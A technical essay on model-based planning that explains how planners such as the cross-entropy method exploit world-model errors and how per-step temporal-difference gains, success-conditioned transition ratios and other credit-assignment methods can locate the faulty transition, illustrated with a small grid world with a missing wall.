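# Finding the Faulty Transition in a Plan from Jumps in Its Predicted Return

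## Why the plan with the highest predicted return may rest on a model error

Model-based planning chooses actions by predicting where they lead. Roboticists use it to control arms and vehicles, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn to act from rewards) use it in games and simulated bodies. It relies on a *world model*, a learned model that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward. A planner tries many action sequences in the world model and selects the one with the highest predicted return. If the world model overestimates the return of some sequences, the search tends to find them, and the selected plan can depend on an event that cannot happen. Sometimes the plan's high predicted return depends on a single wrong step, and repairing the plan or the model requires finding that step.

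A *transition* is one step of a trajectory: a state, an action and the state that follows. A *plan* is a sequence of actions together with the states the world model predicts for them, so a plan of three actions contains three predicted transitions. The *predicted return* of a plan is the sum of the rewards the world model forecasts along it,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

with one term per transition. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and γ = 1 means no discounting. The true return is what the same actions earn in the real environment. A *faulty transition* is a predicted transition that the real environment would not produce, or would produce far less often than the world model predicts.

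A *value function* gives the expected return from a state onward under a given policy (the rule that picks the actions) in a given environment. The same state can therefore have different values in the real environment and in the world model. Planners often add the value of the last predicted state to the score because they cannot search far enough ahead to cover every consequence. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated car whose planner predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, since the results of entering an intersection often come later than that.

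### How a sampling planner searches

The cross-entropy method, or CEM, is one of the standard planners for world models. Reuven Rubinstein developed it for estimating the probabilities of rare events. As a planner it works like this:

1. Draw N action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which starts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Run each sequence through the world model and compute its predicted return (or a predicted cost, in which case lower is better).
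3. Keep the M sequences with the best scores, the "elites".
4. Refit the Gaussian to the elites and go back to step 1.

For the refit, *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) uses the ordinary sample mean and variance of the elite sequences a⁽ᵏ⁾:

μ′ = (1/M) Σ a⁽ᵏ⁾ and σ′² = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (a⁽ᵏ⁾ − μ′)².

After the last iteration, the planner returns the mean of the Gaussian as its plan. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (2026) draws 300 sequences, keeps 30 and repeats this 30 times. It therefore scores 9,000 sequences for one plan without testing any of them in the real environment. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) gives the same budget for a full search.

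### Why the winner is overrated

A candidate can score high because its actions are good or because the world model overestimates their return. The score does not separate the two cases, so the elites contain both. After the refit, the next round draws more candidates near the overrated ones.

Some arithmetic gives a feeling for the size of the effect. Take 300 candidates that are all equally good, each with a true return of 0, and let the model's errors be independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This model has no bias at all. Even so, the best-scoring candidate will have a predicted return of about 2.9 on average, and the 30 elites will average about 1.75. All of that is error. With 9,000 candidates the winner's expected score rises to about 3.8. (CEM's candidates are not independent, and similar sequences share errors, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

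Usually the candidates do differ in quality. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) has a formula for that case. Its subject is language models choosing among proposed changes to themselves, but the statistics carry over. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. If the errors average to zero, the winner's score overstates its true worth by

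(1 − h²) σ κ.

Suppose true returns and model errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Then σ is about 1.41, h² is ½ and κ for 300 candidates is about 2.9. The winner's predicted return is about 4.1 above the average candidate's, but its true return is only about 2 above average. A longer search can reduce the share of the predicted gain that is real, because the candidates' true returns become more similar as the candidates converge, so errors account for more of the remaining differences in score. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) found that success on one navigation task peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations of CEM and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.

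Qu and colleagues prove a general version, and the argument takes three lines. Write P for predicted return, T for true return and e = P − T for the model's error. Let c be the candidate the planner chooses and b the candidate that is truly best. The planner chose c, so P(c) ≥ P(b). Substituting P = T + e on both sides and rearranging gives

T(b) − T(c) ≤ e(c) − e(b).

The left side is the regret, the true return lost by choosing c over b. If the model is unbiased at every fixed candidate, e(b) averages to zero, so the average overestimate of the chosen plan is at least as large as the average regret. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The inequality also shows that only the errors at b and c matter for the regret, so a world model can be wrong about thousands of other candidates without harm. It can also mislead the planner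 even when it is right about nearly all of them.

Real world models are worse off than the unbiased one in this argument. Their errors grow where training data are thin, and a free search goes there. Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Back on Track*, who use CEM to correct a robot arm in the middle of a task, therefore draw their candidates from around the arm's usual actions. They say this reduces the problem without eliminating it. (Generative models that sample trajectories on the condition that they succeed have a related problem, with no explicit search at all.)

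### Model exploitation in experiments and in theory

Researchers use the term *model exploitation* for cases where optimization raises predicted return by using the model's errors. The term has no single origin, but it spread after *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper describes an agent trained only inside a learned imitation of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from ever shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed, which does not work in the real game.

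Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the imitation contained. With very little, the agent survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 survived by an agent acting at random. Part of that gap isn't strictly exploitation, because at that setting the imitation's monsters never shot, no matter what the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. With more randomness, the agent survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

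In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) showed that planning can exploit model errors, as the Doom agent's learned policy did. They compared planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. They trained world models on five episodes of experience, then tracked a plan's predicted and true returns during optimization. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with one control, the two returns stayed close. On Half-cheetah, a simulated runner with six joints, the true return fell while the predicted return stayed high.

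The gap was wider with Adam, an optimizer that follows gradients, than with CEM. In another test on Half-cheetah, with models trained for 300 episodes, planning with CEM earned 10,955 on average, while planning with Adam failed completely because its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. Once Boney and colleagues added a penalty for trajectories unlike past experience, Adam earned 12,796. Adam had failed without the penalty because it was better than CEM at finding the model's errors. A later paper, *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models* (Boney, Kannala and Ilin, 2019), plots the same gap on Half-cheetah with CEM as the optimizer.

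A plan can rest on a model error even when training data is plentiful and the system has few controls. The 2019 work on denoising autoencoders includes an example in which a model of a chemical reactor with three valves was trained on about half a million steps of simulated operation. The Adam optimizer found a plan for raising production that looked fine in the model but broke the pressure limit in the simulated plant.

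*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, concludes that better models mostly cannot avoid this problem. It calls a learned model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A earns more than B in reality but less in the model. The main theorem covers any set that includes some policy together with all small variations of its action probabilities. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from two degenerate cases: either the model or reality assigns every policy the same value, or the two rank all policies identically. In the proof, if some small change to a policy raises its return in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change form the reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must agree everywhere. Considering only near-optimal policies, or only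 nearly deterministic ones, does not prevent exploitability.

In reward hacking, a related problem, the reward function is wrong but the dynamics are right. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that for any finite set of policies, there is an imperfect reward function that doesn't reverse the true ranking of any pair (the 2026 paper adds a mild condition). The same conditions don't guarantee that there is such an imperfect world model, even for a planner that chooses from a finite set of 300 candidates.

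The positive result allows a tolerance ε, so that only reversals by more than ε in both directions count. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities over all states and actions, measured as total variation distance (0 for identical predictions, 1 for predictions with nothing in common). Then no reversal larger than ε exists as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

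H(ε, δ) = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends it to 101, so the horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy. These theorems address only whether a reversed pair exists. The selection argument and the experiments are better evidence on whether a particular planner will encounter one.

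### A grid with a missing wall

A grid small enough to check by hand has the same problem. It has columns x = 0, 1, 2 and rows y = 0 to 3. The agent starts at (0,0), marked S, and the goal G is at (2,1). A wall separates column 1 from column 2 in rows 0, 1 and 2, so the agent can cross only in row 3, the top row.

```
y=3    .    .    .
y=2    .    .  | .
y=1    .    .  | G
y=0    S    .  | .
      x=0  x=1  x=2
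```

Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. A move into the wall leaves the agent where it is and still gives −1. The shortest real route goes up three times, right twice and down twice. It takes 7 steps and has a return of 10 − 7 = 3.

The world model is correct except that it misses the wall in row 0. Nobody can find this error by checking a list of walls, because a learned model has no such list. Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026), in *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, point out that classical motion planners require every state to lie in a known collision-free region. A learned model represents an obstacle only by predicting no motion into it. Here the model wrongly predicts that "right" from (1,0) leads to (2,0), so the plan with the highest predicted return becomes "right, right, up".

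| Step | State | Action | Predicted next state | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | right | (1,0) | −1 |
| 2 | (1,0) | right | (2,0) | −1 |
| 3 | (2,0) | up | (2,1), the goal | −1 + 10 = 9 |

The chosen plan has a predicted return of 7, which is 4 more than any real route can earn. In the model, exactly one of the 64 three-action sequences reaches the goal, by going through a wall that the model is missing, so a planner that maximizes predicted return will choose it. In the real grid, the second move hits the wall, the third takes the agent to (1,1), and the three actions return −3. The prediction error is therefore 7 − (−3) = 10 for the chosen plan and 0 for the best real route. The regret, 3 − (−3) = 6, is within the bound that Qu and colleagues derive.

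The grid also shows that the safe horizon helps little with a fault like this, even after adding the discounting that the theorem needs. For "right" from (1,0), the model assigns probability 1 to a state the real grid never produces, so δ = 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. A model that was wrong about every move would have the same δ, so δ can't be used to locate the error.

The rewards of −1, −1 and 9 do not locate the fault either. The largest belongs to a correct transition, since (2,0) really is next to the goal. Value depends on the environment too. With the best possible actions, (1,0) has a value of 4 in the real grid, where the goal is six steps away, and 8 in the model, where it is two steps away. To find the fault, someone has to compare the predicted transitions with a *reference*, which could be the real system, a simulator, another model, recorded data or a known rule.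 The remaining problem is to identify which of the three transitions produced the false gain of 4, and to choose a reference that would reveal it to someone who does not know about the wall.

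## Splitting a predicted return into per-step gains

Rewards are a poor guide to the faulty transition because they often arrive after the event that earned them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two cars. One is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet, and the other has scraped the wall but escaped a crash. The first car has the higher sum of rewards so far because only the second has been penalized for touching the wall, but the second is in a much better position. A value function measures how good a position is, so adding the change in value to the reward at each step shows where a plan's prospects improved, even if the resulting reward comes later.

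### The per-step gain

Number the transitions from 0, so that transition t leads from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ with predicted reward rₜ. Let V be any function that assigns a number to each state. The *per-step gain* of transition t is

gₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Reinforcement learning researchers call this the temporal-difference error, or TD error, and mostly use it to train value functions. Here it serves to divide up a predicted return. For a plan of three transitions, discount the gains in the same way as the rewards and add them:

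g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂) + γ³V(s₃) − V(s₀).

The values of the intermediate states have disappeared. The first gain contains +γV(s₁) and the second, once discounted, contains −γV(s₁), and the same happens with V(s₂). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For a plan of n transitions that ends in a terminal state, where V is 0, it gives

predicted return = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗgₜ.

If the plan stops earlier, the left side is the predicted return plus γⁿV(sₙ), which is the score that many planners use anyway.

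The identity holds for every V, even a useless one such as V = 0 everywhere, which makes the gains equal to the rewards. The choice of V determines the starting value and how the rest of the return is divided among the steps, so the method needs a V under which sound transitions have gains near zero.

### What a positive gain means

The optimal value function of the real environment, written V*, has this property for good actions. V*(s) is the expected return from s when the agent takes the best action there and keeps acting optimally afterwards. No other action can beat the best one, so every action satisfies

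E[r + γV*(s′)] ≤ V*(s),

where the expectation runs over the next states s′ that the real environment might produce. Subtract V*(s) from both sides and the left side becomes the expected gain. So no real action has a positive expected gain. The best action has an expected gain of exactly 0, and a worse action has a negative one. Knox and colleagues call the shortfall *regret*. They use it to model how people choose between two clips of behavior, and in a task without randomness their regret for a clip is minus the sum of its gains.

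Single outcomes can still be lucky. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, separate the two effects. They treat the environment as an imaginary second player, "nature", which picks the next state after the agent has picked its action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Then define

A = Q(s, a) − V(s) and B = V(s′) − E[V(s′)].

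A, the *advantage*, is the effect of the action ("skill"). B is the effect of nature's choice ("luck"), the amount by which the next state is better than the average one for that action. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the gain is A + γB, and the whole return becomes

V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ(Aₜ + γBₜ).

Their example is two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both have the same A because the draw was fair, so the difference between their returns comes entirely from B. In an environment without randomness, B is always 0.

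This split also shows which term a model error affects. Suppose the world model predicts the right reward but the wrong next state. The action's true effect, A, stays the same because the predicted next state enters only through V(s′) in B. The error therefore appears in the plan as luck that the real environment would rarely or never produce. Computing A and B separately requires knowing which next states the real environment produces, which Pan and Schölkopf trained a generative model to approximate. Computing the gain itself requires only the plan and V, so it is an easy first test.

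A positive gain under a supposed V* can come from chance, a model error or a value function that isn't V*. If the environment is deterministic and the value function is exactly V*, a single positive gain proves that the predicted transition or its reward is wrong. Any plan with a predicted return above V*(s₀) must contain at least one positive gain, because the gains add up to the excess. In a random environment, a positive gain is weaker evidence of a model error, particularly when the planner samples many outcomes and keeps the luckiest.

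The argument fails for the value function of an ordinary policy. Averaging Pan and Schölkopf's identity gives a result that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, which is that the return of a new policy equals the value of the old one plus the new policy's expected advantages, measured against the old values. So a plan that improves on the old policy must have positive expected gains somewhere, even if every transition in it is real. Suppose V in the grid describes an agent that wastes its first move and then acts perfectly, so that V(S) is 2 when the optimal value is 3. The sound first step of the plan then has a gain of −1 + 4 − 2 = 1.

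### The grid under three scorings

The optimal values of (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0) are 3, 4 and 9 in the real grid, and 7, 8 and 9 in the world model. The table compares the rewards with the gains under each set of values.

| Step | Predicted transition | Reward | Gain with real values | Gain with the model's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) to (1,0) | −1 | −1 + 4 − 3 = 0 | −1 + 8 − 7 = 0 |
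| 2 | (1,0) to (2,0) | −1 | −1 + 9 − 4 = 4 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 |
| 3 | (2,0) to the goal | 9 | 9 + 0 − 9 = 0 | 9 + 0 − 9 = 0 |
| Sum | | 7 | 4 | 0 |

With the real values, the entire excess of 4 falls on step 2, the move through the wall, and step 3 has a gain of 0 despite its large reward. Step 2 has a skill of −1 because in the real grid the agent would bump into the wall and waste a move. It has a luck of 5 because the model puts the agent in a state worth 5 more than the one it would really occupy.

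Gains computed with the model's own values don't reveal the fault. The optimal value function of a deterministic model satisfies V(s) = r + γV(s′) along the model's best plan, so every gain on that plan is 0, even if the model contains errors. Here, the missing wall has already raised the values of (0,0) and (1,0) by 4 each, so the gain at step 2 is 0.

### Where the value function should come from

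V must therefore come from somewhere other than the model under test. In some systems this rules out the most convenient choice, the agent's existing *critic* (a network that estimates values), because many agents train their critic on the world model's predictions. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the critic in the agent Dreamer learns only from trajectories that the model generates, and that training makes the critic and the model consistent. According to *R2-Dreamer* (2026), the later DreamerV3 trains its critic on replayed real trajectories as well. Such a critic absorbs only part of the model's errors, so the gains would presumably show only part of a fault.

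A quick way to detect a critic that overestimates returns is to compare its value for the first state of a trajectory with the return the agent then earns in the real environment. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) makes this comparison and finds that the difference stayed high throughout training for agents that learned from a fixed set of data, without new experience to correct them. In the grid, the comparison would reveal a critic that values the start at 7 when no real episode from there returns more than 3.

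The obvious alternative is a value function fitted to real experience, which some agents already have. *Model Embedding Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) updates its value functions only on real transitions, which worked better than any mix of real and simulated ones it tested. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) first fits the critic to real returns with the world model frozen, then uses it to guide learning from imagined experience. A copy of the critic saved between those two stages would work here.

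Real data also has a weakness, which *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) describes. A faulty model can predict states that no real trajectory reaches. Training never corrects the values of those states, so they can be almost anything. The state (2,0) is an example. The only real way into it leads through the goal, where the episode ends, so an agent that starts at S never visits it. If a table of values is initialized to 0 and trained on real episodes, V(2,0) is still 0 after training. The gains of the plan are then 0, −5 and 9, so the largest is again on step 3. A neural network would estimate V(2,0) from similar states, and the estimate might be more or less accurate than 0.

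A second world model can supply values too, by planning in that model from each state on the trajectory. This works if the second model includes the wall. Models trained on the same data may well share the mistake, so a different dataset or a different kind of model helps more than a second copy. Exact values are available only for small problems with known dynamics, where the transitions can also be checked directly. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) computed them for a grid with a key and a door, which has 16,384 relevant states. The planner used the exact real values to score predicted states, but it still failed often when the predictions were wrong about things that mattered, such as the agent's position. Two models whose total prediction errors differed by 1% succeeded 97% and 37% of the time. Correct values therefore do not stop a planner from choosing an impossible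 transition, though comparing the values before and after it can help expose it later.

Finally, V can be a hand-built function, such as minus the distance to the goal. Such a function is independent of the world model, but it can contain the same error. Suppose someone sets V to 10 minus the number of moves to the goal and ignores the walls when counting. The three states then get values of 7, 8 and 9, the same as in the faulty model, and all the gains are 0 again. To avoid this, the distance must count only moves that the walls allow.

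### Errors in the values

No practical value function is exact, but some errors do less harm than others. Let e(s) be the amount by which V overestimates the value of s. The resulting error in a gain is

γe(s′) − e(s).

If V is too high by the same amount everywhere, the errors in the two terms nearly cancel. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) give the example of values that are all 100 too high with γ = 0.99, which changes the TD error by only 1. They use it to warn against treating small TD errors as evidence of accurate values. The same cancellation helps with finding a jump, because a badly biased value function can still show the right step. The exception is a step into a terminal state, where the next value is known to be 0, so nothing cancels and the TD error changes by the full 100.

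If V is too high at only one state, the gain rises at the step that enters that state and falls by about the same amount at the step that leaves it. For example, V(2,0) = 0 is 9 too low, so the gain is 9 too low at step 2 and 9 too high at step 3. Two large neighboring gains with opposite signs are therefore a reason to suspect the value function before the model.

If the predicted returns have independent errors with standard deviation σ at every state, the error in each gain has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ when γ is close to 1. In a 50-step plan, the largest error in a gain will be about 3σ from noise alone. This maximum grows with the number of steps, so longer plans need a higher threshold for flagging a jump.

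Low gains are also weak evidence that the values are right. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value functions on a million real transitions from the policy they were evaluating. The method that minimized TD errors directly got the lowest TD errors, but its values were less accurate than those of a method with larger errors. With data from a different policy, the same method could reach almost zero TD error on every transition in the dataset and still have badly wrong values. This can happen because a dataset leaves out some transitions, and the values of the missing states can be whatever keeps the TD errors in the dataset small.

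Filos and colleagues use the mismatch between a model and a value function as a warning signal. From one state, they run the model for 0 to k steps and each time add the discounted predicted rewards to the discounted value of the state reached, which gives k + 1 estimates of the same value. On a single plan, the estimate after t + 1 steps minus the estimate after t steps is γᵗgₜ, so their signal measures the spread of the running total of the discounted gains. In a small grid, this spread was larger at a state left out of the training data. In video games with procedurally generated levels, it was low on the training levels and higher on new ones, and it shrank on new levels when the agent had trained on more levels. These tests show that the spread can identify unfamiliar situations, but they do not test whether the step with the biggest change is the faulty one.

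The signal was still somewhat useful with Dreamer, even though its critic is trained on the model's predictions. In a walking task with most of the small rewards removed, Dreamer scored 80. A version that averaged the estimates when choosing actions scored 210, and one that also sought out disagreement among them scored 330. So the cancellation seen in the grid may be incomplete when the critic has not fully converged.

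### Planners that score only the final state

Many robot planners don't predict rewards. They take a picture of the goal and search for actions whose last predicted state looks similar to it. They usually measure similarity by the distance between the two in the model's internal representation. In effect, the reward is 0 at every step except the last, so the rewards cannot show where the plan improved.

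The simplest repair applies the same cost to the intermediate states. Let c(s) be the distance from s to the goal and set V(s) = −c(s). Without discounting, and without counting the final cost a second time as a reward, the gain is the drop in cost at each step,

gₜ = c(sₜ) − c(sₜ₊₁),

and the gains add up to the total drop from start to finish. A sudden drop may mean that an object has jumped across the table or that the arm has passed through something.

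But a distance is seldom a value function, because a real route often has to move away from the goal for a while. In the grid, if the cost c is the number of moves to the goal ignoring walls, it rises at the second and third moves of the shortest real route. Along the impossible plan it falls by 1 at every step, so the impossible plan looks smoother. The theorem about expected gains also no longer applies, so a positive gain is ordinary.

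It is better to learn the number of steps between states from recorded trajectories and use minus that number as V. Where recordings are scarce, intermediate goals from a demonstration can help. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested planning toward an image of the completed task on sixteen robot tasks. Using five-step predictions, the model ranked an expert's actions above random ones reliably only five to ten steps ahead, while the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. Nearby subgoals helped the planner more than feedback from the real scene did. They seem likely to help with the gains too, since a cost that is informative only at short range will produce mostly noise when the goal is far away. Each stretch of the plan then has its own cost, so a change in cost caused by switching subgoals must not count as a gain.

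### From gains to a suspect transition

With a value function chosen, the procedure is short:

1. List the plan's predicted states and rewards, and compute V for each state.
2. Compute every gain gₜ and its discounted contribution γᵗgₜ. Check that the contributions add up to the planner's score minus V(s₀), which catches most coding mistakes.
3. Rank the positive contributions and compute the share of their total that belongs to the largest one or two.
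4. Compute gains for real transitions that V was not trained on, and note how large they usually get, for example the level that only 1 in 100 exceeds.
5. Flag the transitions that are high in the ranking and also above that level, and check them against a reference.

In the grid, the largest gain has a share of 100%. If the same total were spread evenly over 50 steps, the largest would have 2%. The share measures only how concentrated the gains are and can be high even if the total is trivial, so it helps to look at the size too. One simple test is to subtract the largest contribution from the planner's score. If the result is close to V(s₀) or below it, that single transition accounts for the plan's apparent advantage over the best real behavior.

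The ranking uses discounted contributions because the planner's score does. The comparison with real transitions uses undiscounted gains because being late in the plan doesn't make a transition more plausible. With γ = 0.99, a jump of 10 at the 101st step contributes only about 3.7 to the score.

Step 4 matters because even the best available V is only an estimate. The transitions must be ones V was not trained on, because training on a transition tends to reduce its TD error. A gain is a difference in value, and *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) offers some evidence about how far to trust such differences. Its critic compares possible actions by valuing the next states that a world model predicts for them. Training a policy on these comparisons raised its success rate from 57.1% to 65.3%, while training on a majority vote among the same actions gave 56.9%.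 The differences were therefore informative on average, but their reliability depended on their size, and the paper concludes that they need calibrating against real outcomes.

A flagged transition is worth checking, but it may not be faulty. It could be a real shortcut that was never used in V's training data. The test also misses faulty transitions that produce no gain, such as one that puts the agent in a different but equally good place, and these will still make the plan go wrong.

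The arithmetic is certain and the argument from V* is a proof, but no published study appears to have measured how often the transition with the largest gain is the faulty one when the value function is learned. The closest measurement is for a detector that finds the wrong patches within a single predicted image of a maze. *MEND* (2026) reports that as the prediction ran on, the total error more than doubled, but the detector's accuracy at picking out the wrong patches hardly changed. This is encouraging for locating errors in long predictions, but it isn't evidence about gains, which the detector doesn't use. The missing experiment would be easy to run by planting one false transition in a simulator's model, letting a planner exploit it, and counting how often that transition has the largest gain.

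### Other ways to divide a return

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known method for crediting a return to single steps, with the aim of speeding up learning when rewards come late. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the sequence so far, processes an episode and predicts its final return after every state and action. Each step's credit is the change from the previous prediction. The method needs complete episodes and their returns, but no separate value function. Under ideal conditions, the credits are differences between successive Q-values, so they telescope too.

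The transition to check is the one that leads into the state where the prediction jumps. Suppose that the network has learned the real grid perfectly and can also predict the return correctly from (2,0). Before the plan starts, the expected return is 3, and it is still 3 after the choice of "right" in (0,0). After "right" in (1,0) it falls to 2, because in the real grid that move hits a wall. The network receives the impossible state (2,0) only with the next input, and the prediction then jumps to 7. The changes are 0, −1 and 5, so the largest is at step 3, one step after the faulty transition. In Pan and Schölkopf's terms, each change combines the luck of the previous transition with the skill of the current action.

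Arjona-Medina and colleagues identify two more ways in which such credits can mislead. If the true expectation has not changed, any change in the prediction is an error and produces a spurious credit. A network without memory is especially prone to this, since it has to predict the return afresh at each step. In addition, a later state often contains traces of what happened earlier, and the network may credit that state and ignore the action that caused it. They reduce the second problem by feeding the network the differences between successive states. Their experiments measured learning. On 52 Atari games, adding RUDDER to a standard algorithm gave higher final scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. Nobody was looking for false transitions. A RUDDER network that learns from the world model's own episodes would also learn to expect the missing wall, just as a critic does. (Some later methods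 are no help here at all. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that divides the return equally among all the steps.)

Gradients take even less computation if the world model is differentiable. They measure how much the predicted return would change after a small change to each action or state, which is different from how much a step contributed, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out. If an optimizer has brought the plan to a maximum away from the limits of the allowed actions, the gradient with respect to every action is 0, including at the faulty step. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, but the result depends on the baseline. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on explaining forecasts, cites a 2020 finding that gradient-based methods do not reliably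 identify which moments in a time series matter.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Let v(C) be what a subset C of the n players earns. In the form that *ReShap* (2026) gives, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets C without i. This is the player's average contribution when the players join in random order. The shares add up to the total minus a baseline, the amount v(∅) that remains with no players. In reinforcement learning the players are often features of a state, as in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), but they can also be steps in time.

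The three actions of the grid plan can be treated as the players, with any missing action replaced by a wait that has a reward of −1. In the faulty model, all three actions together return 7, while every smaller subset fails to reach the goal and returns −3. The total to divide is therefore 10, and each action receives 3⅓. These equal shares show that the plan needed all three actions, but they don't help find the wall. The number of subsets also doubles with every step, reaching about 10¹⁵ for a plan of 50 steps, so in practice people sample random orders instead. *TimeSHAP* (2020) reduces the computation by merging the oldest events into one player with a single share, which would hide a fault early in a plan. The predicted transitions are a better choice of players, with the real outcome replacing each one left out. Step 2 then receives all 10 points, but this calculation needs a reference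 for every transition it replaces.

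## How conditioning on success bends individual transitions

Many world models assign a probability to each possible next state, so a plan can look good because it relies on outcomes that have low probability under the model. Anyone with such a model can calculate how much luck a plan needs at each step, without an external value function. The method comes from *planning as inference*, which treats success as already observed and infers what probably led to it.

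*Towards common-sense reasoning via conditional simulation* (2012) describes making a single decision by conditioning a random simulation of an action and its consequences on success. The simplest way is to run the simulation many times and discard the failures. The remaining runs mostly contain actions that are likely to succeed, but they are also biased in what happened after the actions. For example, if a coin had to land heads for a run to succeed, it lands heads in every remaining run.

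### The posterior transition probability

Let β(s) be the model's probability of success from state s onward. Let β(s, a) be the same probability just after the agent picks action a in s, when the next state is still open. Averaging over the next states gives

β(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

The probability of moving to s′ and then succeeding is p(s′ | s, a) β(s′). Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of success:

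p(s′ | s, a, success) = p(s′ | s, a) · β(s′) / β(s, a).

The left side is the *posterior* transition probability, and p(s′ | s, a) is the *prior* one. Their ratio,

ρ = β(s′) / β(s, a),

records exactly how far the assumption of success has bent the transition. A ratio of 1 means no bending, and a ratio of 100 means that the transition is a hundred times more probable among successful runs than among all runs.

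If the actions are fixed in advance, β(s, a) equals β(s), because the choice of a adds no information. Along a successful trajectory from s₀ to sₙ, the intermediate values of β then cancel:

ρ₀ρ₁…ρₙ₋₁ = β(sₙ) / β(s₀) = 1 / P(success).

So the ratios divide up the plan's total improbability. With fixed actions, log ρ is also the per-step gain for V = log β, with no discounting and no rewards before success. If the actions are random, conditioning also favors those that make success more likely, by a separate factor of β(s, a)/β(s). The log of that factor is the skill term in Pan and Schölkopf's decomposition, and log ρ is the luck term.

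*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) extends the method to graded rewards. It gives each step an imaginary event, "this step was optimal", with probability exp(rₜ). Rewards must be 0 or less for this to be a valid probability, and subtracting the largest possible reward from each one ensures that. Given that all the events happened, a trajectory's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward. The ratio ρ becomes β(s′) divided by its average over the possible next states. For fixed actions, the product of these ratios is exp(total reward) / P(all events).

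### One improbable transition or five

Two plans each have five transitions, and a plan fails if any step has an outcome other than the planned one. In plan A, the third transition has a probability of 0.01 and the others are certain. In plan B, every transition has a probability of 0.4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios in plan A | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
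| Ratios in plan B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | about 98 |

In plan A, the chance of success is 0.01 until the third transition and 1 afterwards. In plan B, it starts at 0.4⁵, or about 0.0102, and rises by a factor of 2.5 at each step. The two plans need almost the same amount of luck, but only plan A has a jump. All five transitions in plan B are equally suspicious, so detecting that the plan is improbable requires testing the whole trajectory.

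The ratio ρ also can't exceed 1/p(s′ | s, a), because β(s, a) is at least p(s′ | s, a) β(s′). A transition that the model gives a probability of 0.5 or more therefore never has a ratio above 2, however much the plan depends on it. In a deterministic model every ratio is 1, because only one next state is possible. The missing wall in the grid is a fault in a deterministic model, so conditioning on success doesn't change the transition's probability, even though the gain computed with real values is 4.

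### A rare event or a wrong probability

Suppose the grid's model were less sure about the wall, and gave "right" from (1,0) a 0.01 probability of passing through and a 0.99 probability of leaving the agent where it is. Conditioning the plan "right, right, up" on reaching the goal raises the probability of passing through from 0.01 to 1, so the ratios for the three transitions are 1, 100 and 1. The real wall is solid, so the jump at the second transition marks a faulty transition.

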